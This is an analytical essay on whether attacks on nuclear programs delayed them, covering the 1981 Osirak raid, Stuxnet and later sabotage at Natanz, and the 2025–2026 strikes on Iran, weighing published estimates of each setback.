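Israel asked France to cancel the sale, and France refused. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor's core at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, where it was awaiting shipment. The French suspected the Mossad. Time's *Attack* reported that the damage delayed delivery by two years, but that looks too long. *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025) reports that the reactor was already in Iraq when the first fuel arrived in July 1980, 15 months after the explosions.

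In June 1980 someone beat Yahia El-Meshad, the Egyptian-born head of Iraq's nuclear program, to death in a Paris hotel. Ramberg, writing for the Arms Control Association, counts three assassinated scientists and thinks their deaths had no material effect on the program. He thinks completely destroying the core in France would have delayed the reactor by years.

Iran was the first country to bomb Osirak's site, the Tuwaitha research center. Its jets attacked on September 30, 1980, eight days into its war with Iraq. The CIA reported the next day that they had hit "only secondary buildings." One Iranian pilot complained that his side might as well have dropped "a sack of rocks," according to Unredacted's *When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012). The bombs did little damage, but the raid interrupted the project because most of the roughly 400 French scientists, technicians and engineers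 working on the reactor left.

The strike also interrupted inspections. Iraq kept the IAEA out for a few months, saying the building was unsafe. The US State Department cabled Paris to ask whether French officials still had access to the fuel. Some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

### Israel's raid and the Security Council

Prime Minister Menachem Begin put the case for an attack to his security cabinet in October 1980. Military intelligence chief Yehoshua Saguy and Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a weapon or worried about the political consequences. Begin prevailed over these objections. He wanted to strike before the reactor started, so that the bombs would not scatter radioactive material.

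On June 7, 1981, eight F-16s destroyed Osirak in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* said that the air force had chosen a Sunday because the foreign experts would be off work, and wrongly claimed that none of them had been harmed.

The raid did Israel little lasting harm. On June 19 the UN Security Council condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter, said Iraq was entitled to compensation, and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. The IAEA's member states later suspended technical assistance to Israel, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reproduces an introduction by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The United States held up deliveries of new F-16s to Israel for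 a few months. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021) describes documents showing that Secretary of State Alexander Haig had proposed condemning Israel harshly but drawing "the line on punishment."

### How much plutonium Osirak could have made

Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium Iraq could have made in the reactor each year. The last column below is based on an assumed six kilograms of plutonium per bomb.

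| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make enough for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | about 1 kg | 6 years |
| Iraqi scientists | about 2 kg | 3 years |
| French | about 4 kg | 18 months |
| Israelis | about 8 kg | 9 months |

Much of the spread probably comes from different assumptions about how Iraq would have misused the reactor. The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) gives 1 kilogram for natural uranium placed in empty core positions, with the reactor running constantly at full power. Its analysts thought a uranium blanket around the core might yield as much as 10 kilograms. The Israeli figure was therefore physically possible, but the analysts "strongly" believed Iraq could hardly build a blanket without the IAEA or the French noticing.

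The French were the bigger obstacle. Their technicians worked at the reactor and filed reports every day, and Iraq had agreed to let them stay until 1989. IAEA inspectors would have come every two to four weeks and would probably have installed cameras before the reactor started. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times, rearrange the core to hide what was missing, and falsify the operating records.

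Even if nobody saw any of this, the reactor would have used up its fuel too quickly. CIA analysts estimated that running it steadily at full power would take about six loads of fuel instead of three or four. Iraq had to get each load from France, which had promised to stop deliveries if it found signs of misuse.

France had also protected the fuel against theft. In July 1980 a French official secretly told American diplomats that France was irradiating the fuel before shipping it, according to declassified cables described in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021). Irradiation makes fuel dangerous to handle and hard to use in a weapon. France couldn't publicize the precaution because the Iraqis did not know about it. It is unclear whether anyone told Israel.

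Defenders of the raid pointed to real gaps in the safeguards. Iraq had kept inspectors out in 1980, and a wartime blackout, like the one it imposed in January 1981, would have made the cameras useless. People constantly move samples in and out of a research reactor, so suspicious movements might not have stood out. Reiter answers that the foreign technicians would still have had to miss the cheating for years, which seems right for as long as they were there. But safeguards can only detect a diversion, not prevent one, and in August 1990, when Iraq no longer cared about the consequences, it ordered its scientists to take safeguarded fuel for a bomb.

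Iraq may have wanted Osirak for practice rather than to supply a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer argues in a brief for the Belfer Center that the reactor was meant to prepare Iraqi engineers in case Iraq later acquired a bigger one without inspectors. If so, any Iraqi bomb was further off than Israel believed when it destroyed Osirak.

### France does not rebuild

Iraq first tried to replace the reactor. The strike had wrecked the containment building and control room but had done little or no damage to many of the underground parts. In 1983 the CIA thought the French could rebuild Osirak in one to three years, but they never did.

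The raid was only one possible reason Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. A few weeks before the raid, François Mitterrand had become president of France, and he was friendlier to Israel and stricter about nuclear exports than his predecessor. The war with Iran kept European engineers away and drained Iraq's money, although Saudi Arabia offered to help pay for a new reactor. France also insisted that any rebuilt reactor use a new fuel called Caramel, which was enriched to only 7 percent and useless in a bomb. France had wanted to supply this fuel before the raid, but Iraq had refused it.

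In 1985 Iraq began planning a secret reactor of its own, Project 182, to be built partly with equipment salvaged from Osirak. The project never got past theoretical studies, and Iraq dropped it around 1988 in favor of enrichment.

### Jafar and secret enrichment

Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was in custody when Israel attacked. Saddam had arrested him after he complained about a colleague's arrest. The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the bombed reactor in 1982, says that Saddam released Jafar in early July 1981 and asked him to lead a secret bomb program (*Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*, Institute for Public Accuracy). Reiter writes that Jafar returned to work in September. Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel, and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret.

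Jafar advised Saddam not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since leaving would confirm what Iraq's enemies suspected. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said. If Iraq stayed, inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and scatter industrial buildings.

*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Iraq had formally decided to enrich uranium by the end of 1981. Its scientists thought centrifuges were too difficult, so they chose electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then published much of the technology. The method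 is slow and takes a lot of labor, but Iraq could make the prototypes itself, and the main equipment was not on export control lists. As a second option, the scientists worked on gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers.

The work went slowly. It was 1987 before Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build its first electromagnetic plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The diffusion group made little progress and switched to centrifuges, with extensive help from German experts from 1988. Iraq told inspectors that it formally decided to build nuclear weapons, also in 1988, because it expected to have its own highly enriched uranium within a few years.

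Outsiders did not detect the secret program, although some of the research went on at Tuwaitha itself, where the IAEA inspected the declared buildings twice a year. Thome (1992), a former IAEA safeguards official, wrote that these visits were the agency's only source of information on Iraq. In June 1983, a year and a half after the enrichment decision, CIA analysts still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program." They thought Iraq's prospects for a bomb depended on whether a foreign supplier sold it a reactor. The State Department's intelligence branch had come closer to the truth in August 1981, when it warned that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in a bomb.

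### How much the program grew

The best-known evidence that the raid backfired comes from Reiter, who wrote that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He took these figures from Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Khidhir Hamza, a scientist whose reliability Albright came to doubt.

The figure of 7,000 people seems roughly right if it includes technicians. *Nuclear* (2004), by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, puts the enrichment office's staff at no more than several hundred in 1982 and the whole program's at several thousand by early 1991. The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians.

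The program's cost is much less certain. Albright puts the cost of Iraq's five enrichment methods at more than $1 billion. That figure leaves out weapon design, but enrichment was by far the largest part of the program, so it is hard to see where another $9 billion would have gone.

The timing of the program's growth matters more for the argument than the totals. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq took serious steps to build a nuclear infrastructure only late in its war with Iran, which ended in 1988. Much of the growth therefore came six or more years after the raid, when Iraq had other reasons to expand the program and would soon have more money for it.

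### How close Iraq was by 1990–91

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule. Albright thought the plant could not have produced 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, Iraq's target for a first batch, before 1992. Even that date assumed that the plant worked well and started with slightly enriched uranium, which Iraq had failed to buy. With natural uranium, it would have taken until 1993 or later. The centrifuge team had one machine working on a test stand and was planning a plant with 1,000.

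Iraq had enriched very little uranium. It declared 640 grams enriched to an average of 7.2 percent and about 685 grams enriched to 3 percent, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. Together these contained less than 70 grams of uranium-235, about half of one percent of what a 15-kilogram batch would have held.

After invading Kuwait, Iraq also started a crash program to turn its safeguarded reactor fuel into a single weapon within six months. The fuel included the 12 kilograms that France had delivered in 1980, which the raid had not touched. The work was several months behind schedule when American bombing stopped it in January 1991. IAEA inspectors later judged that Iraq could have finished a device by the middle or end of that year if it had solved certain technical problems. The planned device was about 120 centimeters across, too big for Iraq's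 missiles, and a missile warhead would have taken much longer.

If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Fields puts the date in the mid-to-late 1990s, and Albright has estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. Braut-Hegghammer's statement that Iraq stood "on the threshold" of a nuclear weapons capability is therefore best read as meaning a few years away, unless the crash program had gone unusually well.

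### Whether Iraq had a weapons program before 1981

Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer both think the raid made Saddam more determined, but they disagree about whether Iraq already had a weapons program. Reiter thinks it did, and that Osirak was part of it. He cites Hamza's account that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in defiance of the treaty. Braut-Hegghammer finds that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist." She describes Iraq's pursuit of a bomb before 1981 as "directionless and disorganized."

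Several of the scientists support her. Jafar wrote in his memoir that the quest for a bomb began with the strike, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). Imad Khadduri, another of the scientists, told the BBC that the attack "jump-started" the program (Ynetnews' *Scientist* (2006)). But men who worked on an illegal bomb have a reason to say that their earlier work was innocent and that Israel provoked the rest. Reiter thinks Khadduri overstates the point.

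The disagreement is partly about what counts as a program. Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons, and his scientists had begun looking at ways to enrich uranium before the raid. But he had imprisoned two of his best physicists, and nobody had given the rest a workable plan. Iraq seems to have had a leader who wanted a bomb but no organization capable of building one. If so, Braut-Hegghammer is closer to the truth, though the raid did not create Saddam's ambition.

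### Did the raid buy time?

Tamsett and Israeli officials argue that the raid forced Iraq off the plutonium route and onto a harder one, which delayed its program through the 1980s. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford 2005), a US Air Force study that draws on interviews with Israeli policymakers, estimates that the strike gained Israel at least five to ten years, though it may also have strengthened Iraq's desire for a bomb. Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official, argued that the delay was just long enough, because Saddam had no bomb when he went to war over Kuwait, and the war ended his chance of getting one.

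In the delay model, how long the raid delayed the first bomb depends on slack. Suppose that Osirak had started in 1982 and Iraq had secretly made 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, as its scientists expected. Iraq would have had enough for a bomb in about 1985. Jafar estimated that enriching uranium instead would have taken until about 1994, so the raid delayed the material by about nine years. But the weapon designers still had problems to solve in 1991. If they would have finished in 1992 with or without the raid, it delayed the first bomb by only two years, from 1992 to 1994.

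Reiter's argument from this unfinished design work is open to question, because Iraq timed its weapon work to its expected uranium supply. If Iraq had been collecting plutonium since 1982, it might have started designing a weapon years earlier. If a design had been ready in 1987, the same raid would have delayed the bomb by seven years. Reiter doubts that a much smaller group of scientists could have solved the design problems sooner than the large program of the late 1980s did. He may be right, but the design date could still have been different.

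Tamsett's case is weaker on the supply of plutonium. Every figure above depends on Iraq being able to make plutonium for three years while French technicians watched, and on France continuing to send fuel. Tamsett also puts Osirak's output at 25 kilograms a year, three times the Israeli estimate. If the French would have caught Iraq, then in practice Iraq could not have used the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb, and losing it delayed the program only slightly.

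### Did the raid speed up the bomb?

Reiter also thinks the raid "may have even hastened" Iraq's program. Lewis, an arms control specialist, quotes this line in *Osirak Revisited* (2005) and agrees, describing the raid as turning a "virtual" bomb program into a real one.

Whether the raid hastened the bomb depends on when Iraq would otherwise have turned to secret enrichment. Iraq made that decision in late 1981, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium about 12 years later. If Iraq would have made the same decision in 1985 without the raid and then worked at the same speed, the raid brought the bomb forward by four years. If Iraq would have decided in 1981 anyway, the raid did not bring the bomb forward.

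Jafar told inspectors that the attack was a good catalyst for enrichment, and that the program could not have gone ahead without it. He was in a position to know, and the timing fits his account. But the war with Iran had begun nine months before the raid and gave Saddam another strong reason to want a bomb. Iraqi scientists were also already studying enrichment, and would eventually have found that Osirak was unsuitable for making weapons. The raid probably brought the decision forward by some years, but nobody knows how many.

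The evidence best fits Braut-Hegghammer's account, in which the raid led Iraq to start a new program but also to take a slower route to a bomb. That account doesn't give a single figure for the net delay. The raid removed a small chance that Iraq would get plutonium from Osirak in the 1980s, and made it considerably more likely that Iraq would have a bomb in the 1990s.

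## Stuxnet and other sabotage of Iranian enrichment

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was a harder target than Osirak. Its main halls are underground, and it enriched uranium in thousands of small centrifuges that Iran could build itself. Instead of bombing it, the United States and Israel apparently spent years sabotaging it, most famously with the Stuxnet worm. Inspectors counted the plant's centrifuges and recorded its output throughout, so there is much better evidence about Stuxnet's effect than about that of the Osirak raid. Even so, estimates range from a two-year delay to a net benefit for Iran.

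### A plant where machines often broke

Natanz used the IR-1, a centrifuge based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen and later passed to Iran. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems who helped decode Stuxnet, estimates in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the IR-1 performed at best half as well as it should have. Iran compensated by building centrifuges faster than they broke. It linked them in cascades, groups of 164 machines that passed uranium gas from one to the next. A protection system shut off any centrifuge that began to fail, while the rest of the cascade kept running.

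*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), the main early study of the damage, cites officials close to the IAEA who said that up to 10 percent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. Engineers could therefore easily mistake sabotage for ordinary breakdowns.

### Two versions of the worm

Stuxnet took over the industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges and made them run the machines in damaging ways. The security company Symantec found that the oldest known version was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. This version closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the centrifuges, and it played back recordings of normal readings so that the operators saw nothing wrong on their screens.

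The 2007 version of Stuxnet could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but it monitored the pressure closely and seems to have stopped before that happened. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to strain the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside the machines, so that they would break early and for no obvious reason. The worm attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013).

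In mid-2009 the attackers released a version that changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. ABC News' *Cyber Superweapon Stuxnet Even Older Than Thought* (2013) reports that the older version was programmed to stop spreading on July 4 of that year, a few days after the new one appeared. Langner, whose team discovered the replay function, says that the 2009 version, unlike the older one, didn't replay recorded readings, though many accounts say it did. It suspended the normal control program, so any display would have kept showing the last normal speed. This method was much cruder. An engineer might have found it by examining the controllers, or heard the machines slow down if he took off his ear protection in the hall.

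The 2007 version of Stuxnet spread only through engineering files, so someone had to carry it to the right computers, knowingly or not. The 2009 version copied itself over local networks and on USB sticks, perhaps because the attackers had lost their original way in. Contractors who worked at Natanz took it to their other clients, and it eventually infected about 100,000 computers worldwide. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, found it in June 2010.

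Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), calls Stuxnet's spread apparently accidental, and Albright and colleagues also thought it unintentional. Langner argues instead that the worm's makers must have expected it to reach outsiders, because it reported back to them about each computer it infected. He is probably right that they accepted some spread, but that doesn't mean they wanted an antivirus company to find the worm. Once it was out, they had no way to remove it from infected controllers, and in August 2010 Iran cut off the internet connections they had been using to monitor and update it.

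### What the inspectors counted

In November 2009 the IAEA counted 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz, the highest number up to that time. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges, more than a tenth of the total.

They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but not a proven one. The centrifuges could also have failed because they were badly made, although it would be odd for them to run so long first. They could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment the worm targeted. But the normal speed in the code matched the IR-1's, and in November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges." Stuxnet probably broke many of the machines, though nobody outside Iran knows how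 many.

The table shows how many cascades were actually enriching uranium, using IAEA counts reported by Albright and colleagues and by Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*

| Date | Cascades enriching | Centrifuges in them |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 30 | about 4,900 |
| August 2009 | 28 | about 4,600 |
| November 2009 | 24 | about 3,900 |
| January 2010 | 23 | about 3,800 |
| August 2010 | 23 | about 3,800 |
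| February 2011 | 31 | up to 5,184 |

The number of working centrifuges fell by almost a quarter in the second half of 2009, but Iran produced significantly more low-enriched uranium between November 2009 and February 2010, when most of the damage seems to have occurred, than in the months before. By early 2011 it was making about 90 kilograms a month, which Jones calculated was 60 percent above the 2009 rate. He estimated that Iran would by then have needed a little over two months to turn its stock into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

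Natanz was still producing far less than that many IR-1s should have, and during 2010 Iran had to feed in more uranium for each kilogram of product. In mid-November 2010 the plant briefly stopped enriching. Albright, Stricker and Walrond, in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010), called the halt mysterious and asked whether Stuxnet was the cause. Iran may also have stopped the plant to remove the worm from its computers.

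### Two years' delay or a net gain

Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, according to David Sanger's 2012 reporting in The New York Times. Langner also estimated two years. Because output was rising, these figures make more sense as estimates of how long Natanz stopped expanding. The plant had 30 cascades enriching in June 2009 and did not exceed that number until about 20 months later. If Stuxnet caused the whole pause, the officials were roughly right about the delay to the plant's expansion.

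But a bomb requires enriched uranium, and Stuxnet probably delayed its production by much less. If Stuxnet put 1,000 of 5,000 working centrifuges out of action for a full year, Iran lost a fifth of a year's output, which the repaired plant could replace in about ten weeks. A February 2011 update from Albright's institute, quoted by Dawn, similarly found that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium.

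The loss could have been larger if Stuxnet also kept Iran from starting centrifuges it had already installed. In November 2009 fewer than half of the machines at Natanz were enriching. Iran had installed 17 cascades in one section but not yet started them, and they were still idle the following August. Engineers who could not explain why their machines were breaking had good reason not to start more. But Iran may have held back for other reasons, and without its internal records we can't tell how much it would have enriched if Stuxnet had never reached the plant.

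The institute suggested that losing 1,000 centrifuges might also matter because Iran had limited materials for building them. It estimated that Iran had enough for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s, according to Iran Times, and had already used up about 10,000 of them, so losing 1,000 more would have taken a large part of what remained. The institute underestimated Iran's supplies, since Iran had installed about 18,000 by late 2013.

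In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, found the evidence of damage circumstantial and concluded that Stuxnet was "of net benefit to Iran," in a passage quoted by Datamation. She argued that the worm exposed weaknesses at Natanz that Iran would otherwise have missed, and that Iran increased its nuclear potential while the rest of the world thought the program had suffered a setback.

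Barzashka argues persuasively that the delay was small, but her claim that Iran gained overall is less convincing. Output rose after the attack, but it might have risen faster if the attack hadn't happened. To show a net benefit, she would need evidence that discovering Stuxnet led Iran to make improvements that outweighed the machines and months it lost. Better computer security protects a plant but doesn't directly increase its output. Her point about complacency is harder to dismiss, because governments that believed they had gained two years had less reason to hurry.

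Over a longer period, the effect is hard to see. According to the Cato Institute's figures, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. It kept growing until Iran agreed to limits in an interim deal that November. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, whom the institute quotes, thinks Stuxnet produced "at best" a temporary slowdown.

Besides delaying enrichment, the operation may have been meant to keep Israel from bombing Iran. According to Sanger, the Bush administration brought Israel into it partly for that reason. Israel did not bomb Natanz until 2025. If Stuxnet had much to do with that, centrifuge counts leave out part of its effect. But Israel had other reasons to hold back, including American opposition.

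### Why covert sabotage tends to stay small

An attacker who wants sabotage to look like natural failure has to know the machines extremely well. Langner argues that Stuxnet's makers must have tested it on a full working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave differently. He also notes that Iran was changing the layout of its cascades, which would have made the 2007 version useless. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange with the political scientist Lucas Kello, Lindsay cites a report that the Bush administration authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. That figure includes projects other than Stuxnet, but it leaves out the expertise that the intelligence agencies already had.

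Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the damage. The need to hide it also limited how much damage the worm could do, because engineers would have investigated if hundreds of centrifuges had crashed at once. Lindsay concludes from this that the planners worried about Iran's defenses, even though those defenses were poor.

Langner sees the restraint more as a choice. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve. He thinks destroying every working machine would have delayed the program by no more than two years, and notes that Pakistan still got the bomb after an earthquake destroyed about 4,000 of its centrifuges in 1981. Breaking a few at a time also made Iranian engineers doubt their own competence. Both explanations may be right, since the attackers had to keep the damage modest to stay hidden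 and would have gained little from a single massive crash.

This kind of sabotage also works fully only once. A government can't make itself immune to bombs, but it can remove malicious software once it finds it and fix the vulnerability that let it in. Iran also benefited from the work of security companies around the world, which analyzed Stuxnet and published their findings. An attacker can try again by other means, as the later explosions at Natanz show, but has to find a new way in.

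Maschmeyer builds these limits into a general theory. He argues that when an operation secretly exploits an opponent's systems, improving its speed, the intensity of its effects, or control over them usually makes the other two worse. Stuxnet's makers wanted precise physical damage that nobody would notice, and they spent about five years developing the malware. The 2009 version spread more easily, which may have helped it reach its target, but its makers lost control of where it went and an antivirus company found it.

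His main test is Russia's hacking of Ukraine. Russian hackers spent 19 months preparing an attack that cut power to part of the country in 2015, and Ukrainian operators neutralized its effects within six hours. A second attack on the grid, in 2016, took 31 months to prepare, and operators dealt with it in 75 minutes. Jason Healey, a specialist in cyber conflict, objected that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors when he concludes that such operations are of little use (Healey 2022). In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) maintained that such operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

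Iran was a relatively favorable case for sabotage. It was building up its capacity gradually and wasn't racing for a bomb, so the attackers had years to prepare. An operation that takes five years to develop would be useless against a program that might finish within months, unless the attacker had started it long before.

### The failed attempt on North Korea

The United States tried a similar attack on North Korea at about the same time and failed, Reuters reported in 2015. Developers made related malware that would activate when it found Korean-language settings on an infected computer. Both countries had dealt with Khan, so North Korea's centrifuges probably resembled Iran's, and much of the technical knowledge would have carried over. But American agents could not get the malware to the machines that ran the weapons program, because few North Koreans had internet access and few foreign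 contractors went in and out of the country.

In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new enrichment plant and said it held 2,000 centrifuges. Knowing how to sabotage centrifuges had not helped the United States there. Natanz was also secretive, but it depended on outside contractors who carried laptops and USB sticks in and out.

### The explosions of 2020 and 2021

Later attacks on Natanz were much less subtle. On July 2, 2020, an explosion wrecked an above-ground building where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium several times faster than the IR-1. Iran called the explosion sabotage and admitted that it would slow production of these machines. Two months later Iran said it was building a replacement hall inside the nearby mountains, where bombs would have trouble reaching it.

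On April 11, 2021, an explosion cut off the power to the underground enrichment halls, a day after Iran had started up new advanced centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially confirm a role. A blackout can delay enrichment even if operators quickly restore power, because centrifuges have to slow down gradually. A sudden loss of main and backup power makes them vibrate and sometimes break apart. David Albright told The Intercept (2021) that he suspected the real aim was to break centrifuges this way.

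An Iranian lawmaker said the attack had destroyed or damaged thousands of centrifuges. If so, it did more harm in one night than Stuxnet had in months. Intelligence officials told The New York Times that Iran could need at least nine months to restore production. Iran's government said that the lost machines were mostly old IR-1s and that it would replace them with better ones.

Maschmeyer distinguishes hiding who carried out an attack from hiding the attack itself. Stuxnet's makers tried to do both, so they had to keep the damage small. Whoever cut the power in 2021 only had to hide their identity, so they could break as many centrifuges as possible. But that attack was public, which put pressure on Iran's leaders to respond. They had not faced that pressure while their engineers were still trying to work out why rotors were breaking.

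### Why Iran went to 60 percent

Two days after the blackout, Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, up from its previous maximum of 20 percent. By April 16 it was doing so in a smaller pilot plant at Natanz. At 60 percent, only two atoms of uranium-238 remain for every three of uranium-235, so very little further enrichment is needed to reach weapons grade. President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as a response to the sabotage.

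There are good reasons to think that the blackout was a pretext for enriching to 60 percent. Iran had been breaking the limits of its 2015 nuclear agreement since 2019, the year after the United States withdrew from it. In December 2020, days after the assassination of Iran's leading nuclear scientist, its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent, which began in January. In February 2021, seven weeks before the blackout, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei said that Iran might go to 60 percent if it needed to. Iran started doing so within days of the blackout, which suggests that its engineers had already prepared. It was also negotiating in Vienna to restore the agreement, and a more alarming stockpile would give it something to trade.

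Iran already had the option of enriching to 60 percent before the blackout, but the attack made doing so easier to justify. The Vienna talks had begun only five days earlier, and Iran had not announced any plan to enrich to that level. Doing so unprovoked would have made Iran look responsible if the talks collapsed. After the attack, Rouhani could call it retaliation, and Iranian officials who wanted a deal would have found it harder to object.

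The attack probably affected the timing of Iran's move to 60 percent enrichment more than the decision itself. Khamenei had already named the figure, and the talks gave Iran a continuing reason to increase pressure, so it might well have taken the same step within a year without the blackout. The strongest counterargument is that the talks might have succeeded first. They were going fairly well that spring but stalled after Iran elected a harder-line president in June. A few months without sabotage might have made a difference, though the talks had bigger obstacles, including disagreement over which American sanctions would be lifted.

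Iran began stockpiling uranium enriched to 60 percent in April 2021, the same week that sabotage broke some of its centrifuges. Even if the sabotage was only a pretext, it worked against the attackers, because the step was easy for Iran to take and the sabotage made it easier to justify. The broken centrifuges were mostly of a model that Iran was already replacing. By the time Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, the stock of 60 percent uranium had grown to some 440 kilograms.

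## Bombing an advanced program in Iran, 2025 and 2026

By June 2025, Iran's stock of enriched uranium mattered more than its enrichment plants. Israel and the United States bombed the plants that month and attacked Iran again in 2026, but most of the uranium probably survived. Inspectors have not seen it since the bombing began.

### What Iran had in June 2025

Iran was enriching uranium at three plants. Two were at Natanz, a main plant with underground halls and a smaller pilot plant. The third, Fordow, is inside a mountain, at a depth usually estimated at 80 to 90 meters. Iran had about 22,000 centrifuges in all, according to David Albright, quoted by Iran International. At Isfahan, a conversion plant made uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, and tunnels under a nearby mountain held enriched uranium.

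The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9.9 tonnes of enriched uranium when the bombing began. Most of this was enriched to 5 percent or less, but 184.1 kilograms were at 20 percent and 440.9 kilograms were at 60 percent. The 60 percent material would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it.

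That last step takes few machines. The Arms Control Association estimates that about 100 advanced centrifuges could turn part of the stock into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within weeks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. An attacker could destroy 99 of every 100 Iranian centrifuges and still leave enough to make a bomb's worth of uranium, if the remaining ones were advanced models.

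### The two campaigns

Israel bombed Iran from June 13 to June 24, 2025. At Natanz it destroyed the pilot plant and the power supply. It also hit workshops that made and tested centrifuges, several sites linked to weapon design, and an unfinished reactor near Arak.

The United States joined in on June 21, dropping 12 deep-penetrating bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso found in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* that the Fordow bombs had struck two ventilation shafts and the Natanz bombs had probably gone straight into the buried enrichment hall. American cruise missiles collapsed the tunnel entrances at Isfahan, but nobody outside Iran knows how much damage they did inside. IAEA head Rafael Grossi thought it "extremely unlikely" that any centrifuges had survived at the three sites, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.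 Five months later, Albright and his coauthors judged that Iran could not enrich uranium in any significant way or make many centrifuges.

The war that began on February 28, 2026 did less damage to the nuclear program than the 2025 strikes. American strikes focused on Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry, and Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei died on the first day. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists three damaged nuclear sites: a centrifuge workshop at Karaj that Israel had bombed in 2025, a heavy water plant, and a plant at Ardakan that processes uranium ore. Strikes also hit entrances to the underground halls at Natanz, perhaps to bury whatever was inside. Iran fired back at Israel, American bases and targets in the Gulf states, and struck Amazon data centers.

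### Months or years

The first leaked estimate, from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, came three days after the American bombing. It found only limited damage to critical infrastructure at Fordow, according to NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back*. The White House called the first news report about it "flat-out wrong." The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* collects the much higher figures that officials then gave. The table gives these and the main later estimates.

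| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| June 24, 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Setback of "a few months" |
| Late June 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | "Years" to rebuild the three sites |
| June 25, 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Setback of "many years" in the ability to build weapons |
| June 29, 2025 | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | "Matter of months" until Iran could enrich again |
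| July 2, 2025 | Pentagon | Setback of one to two years |
| Summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | Nine months to a year to build a bomb, up from three to six months |
| May 2026 | Institute for Science and International Security | Low chance of a working weapon even within one to two years |
| August 2026 | James Acton, Carnegie Endowment | Less than a year to build a bomb |

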